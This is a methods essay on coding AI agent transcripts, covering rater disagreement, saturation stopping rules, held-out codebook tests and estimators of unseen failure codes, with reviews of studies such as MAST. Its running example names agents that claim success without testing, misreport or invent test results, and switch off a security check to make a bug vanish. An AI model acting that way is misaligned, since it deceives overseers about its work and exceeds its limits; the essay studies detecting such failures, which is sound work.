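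In that dataset, the choice between an adjudicator and a majority vote would change a third of the labels and greatly affect how safe the chatbot looks. The gap does not show who was right, because experts may recognise dangers that other people overlook, or may apply company rules that users don't share. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings and poor task design.

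Guerdan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when researchers use such labels to choose an LLM annotator in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label. Most studies force raters to pick only one. Suppose a person and a model both think that yes and no are defensible labels for "I'm happy with how this turned out". If the person tends to pick no in such cases and the model yes, the comparison counts an error even though they interpret the sentence the same way.

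Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every label they consider reasonable, and call these labels a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the annotators selected by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The 31% is the largest gap they found, so it doesn't show how much a typical project would lose.

Forced choices cannot always be converted into response sets afterwards. If five coders split 3 to 2 in favour of yes, it can mean that three think only yes is right and two think only no is, or that all five find both answers acceptable and picked one because they had to. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task leaves raters no room for a second reasonable answer. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a task was as useful for choosing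 an annotator as three ratings per item on a looser task. A team should therefore tighten its definitions first and use response sets only for items that still have more than one reasonable answer, especially since tired coders may tick both boxes to avoid a decision.

The more recent *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that tries to measure how much of the variation comes from each source, including item difficulty, each annotator's bias and situational noise. The model allows for one truth that everyone shares or for truths that differ between people, and includes a diagnostic for which of these suits a task better. A and B's labels would not be enough for this analysis, because with one label per coder for each transcript, the team cannot tell a stable difference in interpretation from situational noise.

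### What a 3 to 2 split loses

Suppose five coders label 200 transcripts for "claims success without testing". They are unanimous on 180 and split 3 to 2 on the other 20, always with a majority for yes. If the team turns each majority into a gold label, all 20 split transcripts count as yes, although the average coder said yes to only 12 of them. Readers who see only the gold labels can't tell these labels from the unanimous ones.

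The loss also affects tests of LLM annotators. Suppose one annotator contradicts the majority on ten of the split transcripts and another contradicts all five coders on ten of the unanimous ones. Both match 95% of the gold labels, but the first matches 95% of the coders' 1,000 individual labels and the second matches 91%. The highest possible score on the individual labels is 96%, because no single answer can match both sides of a split. The first annotator therefore scores almost as high as these labels allow, while the second gave ten answers that no coder gave.

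Some split votes reflect mistakes rather than variation worth keeping. Whether an agent ran the project's code after its last edit is a question of fact, so if five coders split 3 to 2 on it, someone has probably missed a command. But readers can differ on whether a sentence claims success. The team could ask coders these two questions separately, check every split on the first against the transcript, and publish the vote counts for the second next to the gold label.

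## When can coders stop looking for new codes?

Coders A and B discovered that the codebook had no code for invented test results only because they chose different codes for the same transcripts. If both had chosen the same ill-fitting code, they would have missed the gap. A team would rather find such gaps while still building the codebook, but it can't keep reading transcripts indefinitely. Qualitative researchers call the point where further reading adds little or nothing "saturation", although they disagree about what has to be saturated.

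### From full categories to "no new codes"

Glaser and Strauss introduced the term in 1967 as "theoretical saturation" and applied it to one category at a time. A category is saturated when further data no longer help the researcher to develop its properties. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) quotes the original passage, in which Glaser and Strauss also tell researchers to go out of their way to find groups that stretch the diversity of the data. By their standard, twenty ordinary transcripts with nothing new would not be enough to show saturation. For "claims success without testing", the team would also have to look at projects that have no tests, agents that may not run commands, and bugs that are hard to reproduce.

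Later definitions of saturation are less strict. Saunders and colleagues found that some authors define it as the point where no new codes appear. Others decide they have reached it during the interviews, before any coding, when they keep hearing the same comments. When researchers fix the codes beforehand, saturation can also mean having enough examples of each code. A team using a published taxonomy could meet that criterion even if its transcripts contained a lot of behaviour that the taxonomy doesn't cover.

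Braun and Clarke's *To saturate or not to saturate?* describes a study of 25 interviews in which Hennink and colleagues distinguished code saturation from meaning saturation. They defined code saturation as the point where no additional issues turn up and the codebook begins to stabilise, and meaning saturation as the point where the researchers fully understand the issues and find no further dimensions or nuances. The first interview produced 53% of the codes, and the study reached code saturation after nine interviews. Common codes for concrete things had also reached meaning saturation by then. Rarer codes for abstract things, such as emotions or judgements, needed 16 to 24 interviews or never reached it.

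The difference matters when other people will apply the codebook. Coders needed no new code for the agent that rewrote a loop after passing its tests, but the case changed the definition of "claims success without testing" and therefore that code's count. A team should track changes to definitions as well as new codes, as the student study of ChatGPT did.

### Sixty interviews in sets of six

Funders and ethics committees usually want to know the number of interviews before a study begins, when nobody can say where saturation will occur. In 2006, Guest and colleagues searched 24 methods books and seven databases for guidance. They found only seven sources that recommended a number, and five of those gave no evidence for it. They then examined how quickly a codebook filled up in their own interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, recording its state after every six interviews.

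| Interviews | New codes | Changes to definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 4 |
| 7–12 | 20 | 17 |
| 13–18 | 5 | 7 |
| 19–24 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–30 | 2 | 2 |
| 31–36 (Nigeria) | 2 | 3 |
| 37–60 | 3 | 0 |

The first six interviews produced 80 of the 109 Ghanaian codes (73%), and the first twelve produced 100 (92%). The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five new codes. Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview.

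Common codes appeared especially early. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, 34 were in the codebook after six interviews and 35 after twelve. Of the 39 least common codes, 18% were still missing after twelve. The definitions took longer to settle than the list of codes. Fifteen of the 36 changes to definitions came after the twelfth interview, though most of the 36 only clarified when to use a code.

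Guest and colleagues warn against assuming that six to twelve interviews will always be enough. Their interviewers asked all the women in the study the same questions in the same order, the women had similar experiences, and the study had a narrow aim. Researchers who cite the result often leave out these conditions. Braun and Clarke point to a study of videos that cited it and called twelve the minimum sample for reaching saturation.

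The percentages have a more basic flaw. They compare the codes found so far with the codes found by the end of the study, so every study reaches 100% at its last interview, however many codes it has missed. Guest and colleagues' first twelve interviews contained 92% of the codes found in all 30 Ghanaian interviews and 88% of those found in all 60, but the figure would have been 100% if they had stopped at twelve.

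### A rule to apply while reading

One way to avoid the problem is to compare new codes with codes from the start of the study. Francis and colleagues had proposed something similar for interviews based on an existing theory. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, they told researchers to choose an initial sample size in advance, such as ten interviews, and then continue until a set number of further interviews, such as three, added nothing new.

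Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turned this into a ratio with three settings. The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose codes serve as the point of comparison. The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which the researcher then counts new codes. The new-information threshold is the highest ratio that the researcher will accept as saturation, either 5% or 0%:

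new information = (new codes in the run) / (codes in the base)

If the result is above the threshold, the researcher moves the run forward by one interview and calculates again.

Suppose the team in the running example reads all 150 transcripts outside the held-out sample in random order, in batches of ten. It chooses a base of four batches and a run of two.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13–15 |
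|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The base contains 20 codes. Batches 5 and 6 add three, which is 15% new information. Batches 6 and 7 add one, which is 5%, so a team using the 5% threshold can stop after 70 transcripts with 23 codes. In the notation of Guest, Namey and Chen, the team reached saturation at 5⁺² batches, meaning five batches plus two to confirm that few new codes were appearing. With the 0% threshold, the team has to continue until batches 9 and 10, which add none, and stops after 100 transcripts with 24 codes.

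Coders who follow either rule would miss the code from batch 12. Suppose that code describes an agent that made a bug disappear by switching off a security check. It may be the most important finding in the project, but the ratio gives it the same weight as a code for untidy comments.

The 5% threshold is also useful only with a fairly long codebook. If the base has fewer than 20 codes, a single new one exceeds 5%, so both thresholds amount to the same rule. Kortix's *error analysis*, a set of instructions for an AI assistant that guides a user through reading transcripts, recommends only five to ten categories, which is too few for the thresholds to differ.

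### How much the rule leaves out

Guest, Namey and Chen tested their method on three finished interview studies. They used a bootstrap to create 10,000 artificial versions of each study, with the interviews in random order. For each version, they recorded where the rule would have stopped and what share of the study's codes had turned up by then. The table gives the medians for a base of four interviews and a run of two. The interview counts exclude the run, so a researcher would need two more interviews than the table shows.

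| Study | 5% threshold | 0% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men on seeking health care | 6 interviews, 78% of codes | 11 interviews, 87% of codes |
| 48 mothers on medical risk and research in pregnancy | 6 interviews, 79% of codes | 11 interviews, 87% of codes |
| 60 women in Kenya and South Africa at higher risk of HIV | 9 interviews, 64% of codes | 12 interviews, 69% of codes |

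When new information fell to 5%, between a fifth and a third of the codes were still missing, so the 5% threshold does not mean that coding is 95% complete. Even after two interviews in a row with nothing new, 13% of the codes were missing in the first two studies and 31% in the third. Increasing the base from four interviews to six made almost no difference. With a run of three interviews and the 0% threshold, the median number of interviews rose to between 14 and 16, and the median share of codes found rose to between 76% and 90%.

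The bootstrap probably makes the rule stop slightly too early, because it can draw the same interview twice and the second copy can't add any codes. In 13 draws from 40 interviews, the chance of at least one repeat is 89%.

Guest, Namey and Chen acknowledge that the thresholds are subjective and that nobody can know what five more interviews would have added without doing them. The method's main benefit is that readers can see how strict a team was. A team can tell them more by publishing the number of new codes in each batch, as in the table for the running example.

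### The rule of 100 and 20

People who evaluate AI products often use a simpler rule. Husain, in *Why is "error analysis" so important in LLM evals*, an earlier version of the guide by Husain and Shankar, suggests reading at least 100 transcripts and stopping when about 20 in a row turn up no new category. Kortix gives the same numbers but adds that the right number depends on the system's complexity. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, keep the minimum of 100 transcripts but no longer say how many in a row must add nothing new.

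Husain calls the figure of 20 a rough heuristic. The rule works like the 0% threshold with a run of 20 transcripts and a minimum sample. In the running example, it also stops the team after 100 transcripts, before they reach the one in which the agent switched off the security check.

The rule suits its purpose, which Husain describes as prioritising the most frequent failures over catching every possible one. A failure that occurs in 10% of transcripts will almost certainly appear among the first 100, but one that occurs in 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing. A company deciding what to repair next may accept that risk, but a team looking for sabotage should not. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases.

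Their current procedure of having an AI agent search for known failures after the first 30 transcripts also makes it harder to tell when to stop, because transcripts selected for resembling known failures are less likely to contain unknown ones. If the last 20 transcripts came from such a search, the lack of new categories may be due to how they were selected, and the remaining transcripts could still contain new ones.

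Only randomly drawn transcripts should therefore count towards the final run. Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that a small random batch can miss rare cases, so targeted searches are still useful. The team could read the longest transcripts, or those with the most tool calls, and add any codes it finds there. It would then return to random batches to decide whether to stop.

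Coders who reach saturation on one version of a system may still find new codes in later versions. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis after a change of model, a new feature or a revised prompt, with at least 100 fresh transcripts each time.

### What moves the stopping point

Two teams that apply the same rule to the same transcripts can stop at different points if they read them in different orders. Suppose three of the 150 transcripts show some unusual behaviour. In a random order, there is a 15% chance that all three come after the 70th transcript, where the team stopped under the 5% rule.

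Reading transcripts in the order a benchmark stores them is riskier. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests included ten attempts by each model at every task. A coder who read one model's transcripts task by task could find no new codes in a run of 20 transcripts that covered only two tasks. Shuffling the transcripts helps, and so does measuring the run in tasks instead of transcripts.

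Small batches also make it easier to stop by chance. If an agent shows a failure in 35% of its transcripts, two transcripts in a row will contain no failure 42% of the time. A run of two transcripts could therefore end the search almost immediately. Large batches avoid this but make the result less precise. In 2006, Guest and colleagues updated their records every six interviews, so they could locate saturation only to the nearest six.

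Broad codes reach saturation sooner than narrow ones. A team needs to see only one of the four behaviours covered by "unreliable verification" to create that code, but finding a separate code for each behaviour takes longer. Guest and colleagues had met researchers with more than 500 codes and note that others extract only four or five themes from a large dataset. Guest, Namey and Chen argue that their ratio cancels out such differences, because finer coding increases both the number of new codes and the number of codes in the base. The differences cancel out only if both numbers increase in the same proportion. When a team splits a common behaviour into rarer ones, some of these tend to appear only after the base, so the finer codebook will usually take longer to reach the threshold.

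A team that requires three similar cases before it creates a code will also see fewer new codes than one that requires a single case. Coders can also put unfamiliar behaviour under "other", which makes the codebook look complete while the "other" pile grows. Tired coders may stop noticing new behaviour. Saunders and colleagues point out that saturation follows directly from coding decisions, so it isn't independent evidence that the coding is good. Before stopping, the team could reread the "other" pile and ask someone who hasn't read any transcripts to code the last two batches.

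A mixture of agents or benchmarks usually delays saturation, and it can also hide a gap in the codebook. Hagaman and Wutich studied 132 people at four sites. According to Braun and Clarke, the study found that 16 or fewer interviews were enough to identify the common themes at any one site, but themes that cut across sites required 20 to 40. If 10% of a team's transcripts come from a second agent, a random run of 20 transcripts has a 12% chance of containing none from that agent. The team might then declare its codebook complete for an agent it has barely seen. It should apply the stopping rule separately to each agent or benchmark that it plans to report on.

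### Why interview numbers do not transfer

An interviewer can raise every topic with every participant, so one interview can supply many codes. Guest and colleagues asked all 60 women the same 16 main questions, followed up on important answers, and asked further questions if someone had left out a topic. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in Australian care homes that used the 2020 method, the first interview with a family carer produced 22 codes and the fifth produced none.

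A transcript contains only the behavior that one task brought out. If the test runner works, the coder doesn't learn what the agent does when the runner fails, and can't ask a follow-up question to find out. A successful attempt may produce no failure codes.

Interview studies also tend to look for experiences that many participants share. Guest, Namey and Chen cite a calculation by Galvin that six interviews have a better than 99% chance of revealing a theme shared by 55% of a population. Six transcripts have only an 11% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 2% of transcripts. Repeated attempts by one agent at one task may resemble each other more closely than different people's experiences do, so coders might reach saturation on them even sooner than in an interview study, but the resulting codebook would cover only that agent on that task.

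### Can codes run out?

Braun and Clarke object to the idea behind all these rules. In their approach, reflexive thematic analysis, researchers create codes by interpreting the data. Braun and Clarke compare the opposite view to archaeology, where the researcher digs up meanings that were already there. If meaning depends partly on the reader, further reading can always produce new codes, and no analysis is ever complete. The researcher may also rename, split, merge or abandon codes during the analysis, so there is no fixed list to complete.

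Braun and Clarke also doubt that early saturation is much of an achievement. Many studies that report it use broad codes for what people explicitly said, and some take those codes from the interview questions. Saturation is almost inevitable when everyone answers the same question and the theme comes from that question. Braun and Clarke suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards, partly because reviewers ask for it and checklists include it.

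A set of codes for AI transcripts can reach the same meaningless saturation. If a team starts with ten failures from an earlier paper and its coders look only for those, no new codes will appear. The objection also applies to the first reading of transcripts, when the team is still working out what is worth noticing.

This objection has less force against a stopping rule for a codebook meant as a measuring instrument. Braun and Clarke themselves accept that saturation is coherent in approaches that use a fixed codebook and test agreement between coders. Guest and colleagues conceded in 2006 that anyone can find endless ways to divide up even a small dataset. They asked only how many interviews particular analysts, with a particular method and aim, need for a solid understanding of the subject. A team that stops under such a rule is predicting that its own coders would add little by reading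 more transcripts of the same kind, and it can test that prediction on transcripts it has set aside.

The prediction doesn't cover readers with other interests. A security specialist might open the same 100 transcripts and notice that the agent prints passwords to a log file, which two coders looking for false reports had passed over. The team could write that two coders looking for unsupported claims read 100 transcripts in random order and added no codes in the last 20, rather than that "saturation was reached".

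## How can a finished codebook be tested on held-out transcripts?

Suppose the team in the running example stopped reading after 100 of its 150 development transcripts, with 24 codes. It can now test the codebook on the 50 transcripts it set aside.

### Running the test

The team has to split its transcripts before anyone reads them, because people who have seen a transcript may unintentionally write definitions that suit it. Likewise, if a language model has already searched all the transcripts for possible codes, none of them is held out. When an agent has attempted each task several times, all attempts at a task belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test mostly shows that the codebook fits the tasks used to develop it.

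The team then freezes the codebook, and two coders independently apply it to the 50 transcripts. They get one extra option, "not covered", for relevant behaviour that no entry describes, and they add a note each time they use it, as they do for "other". The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026), a study of where agent runs fail, also requires a written description from anyone who picks the category for unlisted failures.

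The team also needs to define in advance what counts as a gap, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that an existing code fits. For example, a transcript could count as a gap if at least one coder flags it and a third person, who didn't write the codebook, cannot place the behaviour under any entry without rewording that entry. Under this rule, a definition that is too narrow counts as a gap, but a missing example does not.

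Suppose the coders flag three transcripts and the third person confirms one, in which the agent made the bug disappear by installing an older version of a library. The team adds a code for this. It now needs a fresh sample, because it can't test the revised codebook on the same 50 transcripts it was revised to fit. The team read the development transcripts in random order, so the 50 it never reached are as good as a new random sample. In one of them, the agent switches off a security check, so the team needs another code and, strictly speaking, another sample.

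A team that keeps testing samples until one contains no uncovered transcripts can pass by luck, as with repeated rounds of agreement testing. If the codebook still left 2% of transcripts uncovered after every revision, each sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing none of them, and at least one of three samples would contain none 74% of the time. The team should publish every round and state which codes it added after the last test.

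### What a clean sample rules out

Let p be the true share of transcripts that the codebook doesn't cover. The probability that n random transcripts include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Transcripts, none uncovered | 95% upper limit on the uncovered share |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
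| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a codebook covers every transcript in a held-out sample of more than about 30, the 95% upper limit on the share of transcripts it doesn't cover is approximately 3/n, where n is the sample size. If the sample contains uncovered transcripts, the limit is the share at which there would be a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer. One uncovered transcript in 50 gives a limit of 9.1%, and two give 12.1%.

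These limits apply only if the team fixed the sample size in advance, so they don't apply to the last 20 transcripts of the development phase, where the team stopped because no new codes had turned up. The transcripts must also be independent. If the 50 held-out transcripts were five attempts at each of ten tasks, and all attempts at a task showed the same behaviour, the team would have only ten independent observations and the limit would be 26%.

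The same formula gives the sample size needed to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance that n transcripts contain no case of it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 transcripts.

### A sample-size tool and its critics

*Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses* (Fugard and Potts, 2015) extends this calculation into a planning tool for interview studies. Researchers enter the prevalence of the rarest theme they want to find, the number of instances they need, and their desired probability of finding at least that many. For an 80% chance of finding at least two instances of a theme that 10% of people share, they need 29 participants. For the same chance of finding at least two instances of a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts, they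 need 299 transcripts. A second instance helps a team write a new code, because one case rarely shows what the code should include and exclude.

The tool drew immediate objections. Emmel (2015), in *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, argues that it treats a theme as a variable, whereas in most qualitative research the meaning of a theme develops during the analysis. Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object to the tool, as they do to saturation, on the grounds that researchers create themes rather than discover them. They also worry that funders and reviewers will use the tool to judge studies it doesn't suit, although Fugard and Potts present it as a planning aid, not a requirement.

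Other objections are statistical. Sim, Saunders and colleagues, in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, point out that such formulas assume that sampling is random, participants are independent and researchers can estimate a theme's prevalence beforehand. A researcher who expects a prevalence of 15% would plan 19 interviews for a 95% chance of finding the theme at least once, but would need 29 if the true prevalence were 10%. Guest and colleagues add that someone who doesn't mention a view in an open-ended interview may still hold it.

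Most of these objections no longer hold when coders apply a frozen codebook to transcripts. Each code is then a variable, because the coder has to decide whether it applies. Emmel accepts Fugard and Potts's tool for designs in which theme and variable are interchangeable, and Braun and Clarke concede that it may have some value for research that relies on a codebook and agreement between coders. Evaluators can usually sample transcripts at random. They don't need to know a code's prevalence, because the tool also lets them enter the lowest prevalence they care about. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* notes that the same reasoning works for observed behaviour.

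The objection that transcripts may not be independent still applies, especially to repeated attempts at one task. Coders also miss cases, so they need a larger sample. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs and coders notice only 60% of its cases, they need 498 transcripts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

Random reading is a slow way to find rare codes. Sim and colleagues describe simulations by van Rijnsoever of a population with 101 codes whose average probability of appearing was below 10%. Finding them all took more than 1,000 randomly chosen informants, but only 46 when each one was certain to add at least one new code. No team can choose that well, but the difference suggests how much targeted searches can help.

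### Estimating the codes nobody has seen

A team can also estimate what is missing from its development data, mainly by using the rare codes. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* makes the same point for species, explaining that rare species carry almost all the information about undetected ones.

The Good-Turing estimator, from 1953, uses the species that appear only once in a sample. Its main result, as given in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025), is that if f₁ species appear exactly once among n individuals, the probability that the next individual belongs to a new species is about f₁/n. This is because, if we removed each individual in turn, its species would be missing from the remaining sample in exactly f₁ of the n cases.

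A transcript can have several codes, so the team should count the transcripts that contain at least one code found in no other transcript. Suppose 6 of the 24 codes appeared only once, each in a different transcript. The chance that the next transcript contains something the codebook doesn't cover is then about 6%, so the team should expect about three such transcripts among the 50 held-out ones. It found one. If the true share were 6%, it would find one or none about 19% of the time.

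The estimate is very rough in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the Good-Turing estimate is within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n) of the true value. The margin is 52 percentage points for 100 observations and about 5 points for 10,000. The typical error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. Still, a clean held-out sample of 100 gives a far tighter limit.

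Estimators by the statistician Anne Chao address a different question: how many codes are missing in total? Chao2 suits transcripts because it only needs to know whether each code appears in a transcript. In the notation of Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, it is

S = S_obs + [(T − 1)/T] × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

where S_obs is the number of codes found, T is the number of transcripts, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of codes that appear in exactly one and exactly two transcripts. If 3 of the team's codes appeared in two transcripts, the estimate is 24 + 0.99 × 36/6 = 29.9, so about six codes are missing.

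The formula follows from a model in which all codes are equally rare. In that model, the ratio of codes seen once to codes never seen is about twice the ratio of codes seen twice to codes seen once. With 6 codes seen once and 3 seen twice, this gives 6 never seen. Real codes differ in how rare they are, which usually means that more than 6 are missing, so the estimated total is best read as "at least about 30". Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimators of this kind gave accurate lower limits for several simulated populations but tended to underestimate the total when the sample was small and the species varied widely in frequency.

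Both estimators assume that the transcripts are a random sample from one unchanging population, that the definitions stay fixed, and that coders identify every code correctly. Chao2 also assumes a finite number of codes, which Braun and Clarke would dispute. The estimate covers only codes that the same coders would create at the same level of detail.

Errors in rare codes distort the estimate most. Khalighifar and colleagues simulated a site with 100 species and found that Chao2 settled on the correct number after about 150 days of observation. When they added ten false species to imitate extremely rare recording errors, the estimate later rose above 100 and stayed too high. In the running example, if one of the six codes seen once was a coder's mistake, the estimate falls from 30 to 27. Ecologists have developed statistical corrections for this, but a coding team can reread the six transcripts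 instead.

The estimates also depend on the rules for creating codes. If a team adds a code only after finding three similar cases, as in the student study of ChatGPT, no code will start with only one or two cases. Both estimators would then suggest that no codes are missing, whatever the transcripts contain.

### Unseen failures of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to perform reliably. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address a problem closer to the coding team's in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They ask how long a developer should test an agent before the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is acceptably low.

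A developer will want to check the results as they come in and stop when the limit is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues use a betting argument. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the chance of a new failure is still at least 10%. In the simplest version, each session without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each new failure cuts it to a tenth. If the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the claim is false. Getting there from the start takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure, compared with 29 for a sample of fixed size. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, since almost every failure is new at the beginning.

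Li and colleagues tried the method on 5,001 real coding-agent sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset. A language model described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. They drew sessions at random, which let them compare their limit with the true chance of a new failure, which started at about 15%. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance had fallen below 10%.

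That number depends heavily on how broad the categories are. The failures came from at most 1,033 sessions, or fewer than two failed sessions per category, and many failures counted as new only because the categories were so narrow. As with saturation, a codebook with 24 broader codes would probably have reached the same limit much sooner.

The method can also correct for differences between the test sample and real use if the developer knows how much more or less likely each task was to appear in the sample. It cannot account for severity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a failure too rare to appear in testing could still do great harm.

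### Coverage, agreement and new agents

A held-out sample can show whether the codebook has a code for everything (coverage) and whether coders apply the codes in the same way (agreement). Neither implies the other. A codebook whose only code is "something went wrong" covers every failure, but coders may disagree about when it applies. Two coders may also agree perfectly on 24 codes when the codebook is missing a twenty-fifth.

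*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how many errors its taxonomy covered and how closely annotators agreed when applying it. The taxonomy describes what goes wrong when several language models discuss a question. Three annotators first described the errors in 200 failed discussions without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of its detailed codes. The annotators then assigned codes from the taxonomy. The overlap between their sets of codes averaged 0.73 for the detailed codes and 0.82 for the six broad categories, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

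Asking for free descriptions first tests coverage well, because the annotators can't fit what they see into codes they don't know. But the researchers had built the taxonomy from 3,211 of their 3,543 failed runs, so most of the 200 discussions had probably contributed to it. The overlap figures also aren't corrected for chance. Two of the broad categories applied to 94.9% and 83.4% of the failed discussions, so the labels of annotators who always ticked both would overlap substantially even if they hadn't read the discussions.

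*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied the 678 instructions that a user gave Claude while it wrote a 21,000-line program. Leith sorted them by purpose, such as planning or code review. Two language models from different companies applied the finished codebook. Leith excluded the 166 instructions viewed during development, and the models' agreement on the 512 held-out instructions was κ = 0.808.

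This is better evidence than a κ from the development data, but the 512 instructions were left over from development, not set aside at the start. To refine the codebook, Leith had both models code random samples of up to 600 parts of instructions and reviewed the cases on which they disagreed. The 166 instructions removed are unlikely to contain 600 parts, so Leith seems to have removed only those a person had looked at, many of which the models would have disagreed on. The remaining 512 may therefore be easier to code than average, which would make κ too high.

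Agreement between two models also doesn't show that people would apply the codes the same way. A human researcher coded 55 parts of instructions and reached a κ of about 0.71 with each model. Those parts came only from categories with at least 25 instructions, so 11 of the 20 categories had a human check. The final list has no "other" category, so the score of 0.808 doesn't show whether any of the 512 instructions needed a new code.

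Neither test shows how the codebook would perform on a different agent or kind of task. To find out, the team has to measure coverage and agreement again on a separate sample from the new source, as the MAST team did on systems it hadn't used to build its taxonomy. A new source may also need new categories. Leith started from a taxonomy by Tang and colleagues, who had studied chats with assistants inside code editors and excluded agents that run from the command line, and had to add four categories. Two reflected the new kind of agent, including one for coordinating several sessions on the same project. A third filled a gap in the original taxonomy, and the fourth gave version control its own category because it came up so often.

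The frequencies changed even more than the list of codes. Reports of failures fell from 24.0% of messages in the earlier study to 1.77% of instructions, while questions about how the project worked rose from 8.2% to 25.7%. Since κ depends on how common each code is, an agreement score from the editor chats would not have carried over to the instructions, even with equally skilled coders.

### Why a small "other" pile proves little

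Teams sometimes support a codebook by citing how few cases ended up under "other". For example, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), two researchers developed seven categories from 100 passages in which an agent gave its reasons just before ending a task early. A language model then sorted all 14,025 such passages and gave 98.3% of them one of the seven codes. It flagged the other 245 as new or ambiguous, and the researchers left these out of their overall analysis.

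The model was told to propose a new label only when none of the seven categories applied, but one of them nearly always applies if read broadly enough. If 5% of the passages needed a new code and the model noticed this in a third of them, it would still have assigned about 98.3% of all passages to the existing seven. The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and reached a κ of 0.83 with the model, but people who think in the same seven categories are likely to stretch them in similar ways. The 245 passages the model flagged would have been the best place to look for an eighth category.

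Human coders stretch codes as well. Choosing "not covered" takes more work than choosing the nearest code, especially if the coder has to write a description. Coders may also feel that a "not covered" label reflects badly on the codebook or on their knowledge of it.

A team can measure this tendency by removing a code from the codebook. In the running example, it could delete "misreports test result" from a copy and give that copy to new coders, along with ten transcripts that clearly show the behaviour and some that don't. If the coders choose "not covered" for six of the ten and force the other four into "claims success without testing", they notice about 60% of gaps. The upper limit from a clean sample of 50 then rises from 5.8% to 5.8 / 0.6, or 9.7%. Ten transcripts give only a rough estimate, and a gap that nobody has thought of may be harder to notice than one the team created on purpose.

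## What have studies of AI agents reported when they used these methods?

Several research teams have built a codebook for AI agents from a sample of their data, measured agreement, and then had a language model code the rest. The studies differ widely in how much data people labelled and how they tested the result. The earliest of the five studies compared here produced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that later studies often use as a reference point.

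### How MAST was built

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked why teams of language-model agents often do little better than a single agent. In one such system, ChatDev, agents act as a software company's chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. The researchers collected 150 transcripts from five systems that worked on programming and mathematics problems. They used theoretical sampling to choose systems that differed in purpose and organisation.

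Six experts read the transcripts without a preset list of failures. They used open coding, compared new cases with earlier ones, and stopped when further reading gave them no new insights, a point they call theoretical saturation. The codebook has 14 codes in three categories: system design (for example, an agent repeats steps it has already completed), misalignment between agents (one withholds information that another needs), and verification (the result isn't checked properly).

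The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on them. If the experts divided the transcripts among themselves, they had about 48 minutes for each, or five lines a second. If every expert read all 150, they had about eight minutes for each. Either way, they must have skimmed, so they could easily have missed less obvious failures. Cemri and colleagues don't report how many new codes each batch produced, so readers can't judge how strict their saturation rule was. They say that MAST may not cover every failure.

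Three annotators then independently labelled five transcripts drawn at random from the same collection. They discussed their differences, revised the codebook and repeated the exercise, for three rounds and 15 transcripts in all. The discussions alone took about ten hours. Cohen's κ averaged 0.88 in what the paper calls the final rounds.

### How much five transcripts can show

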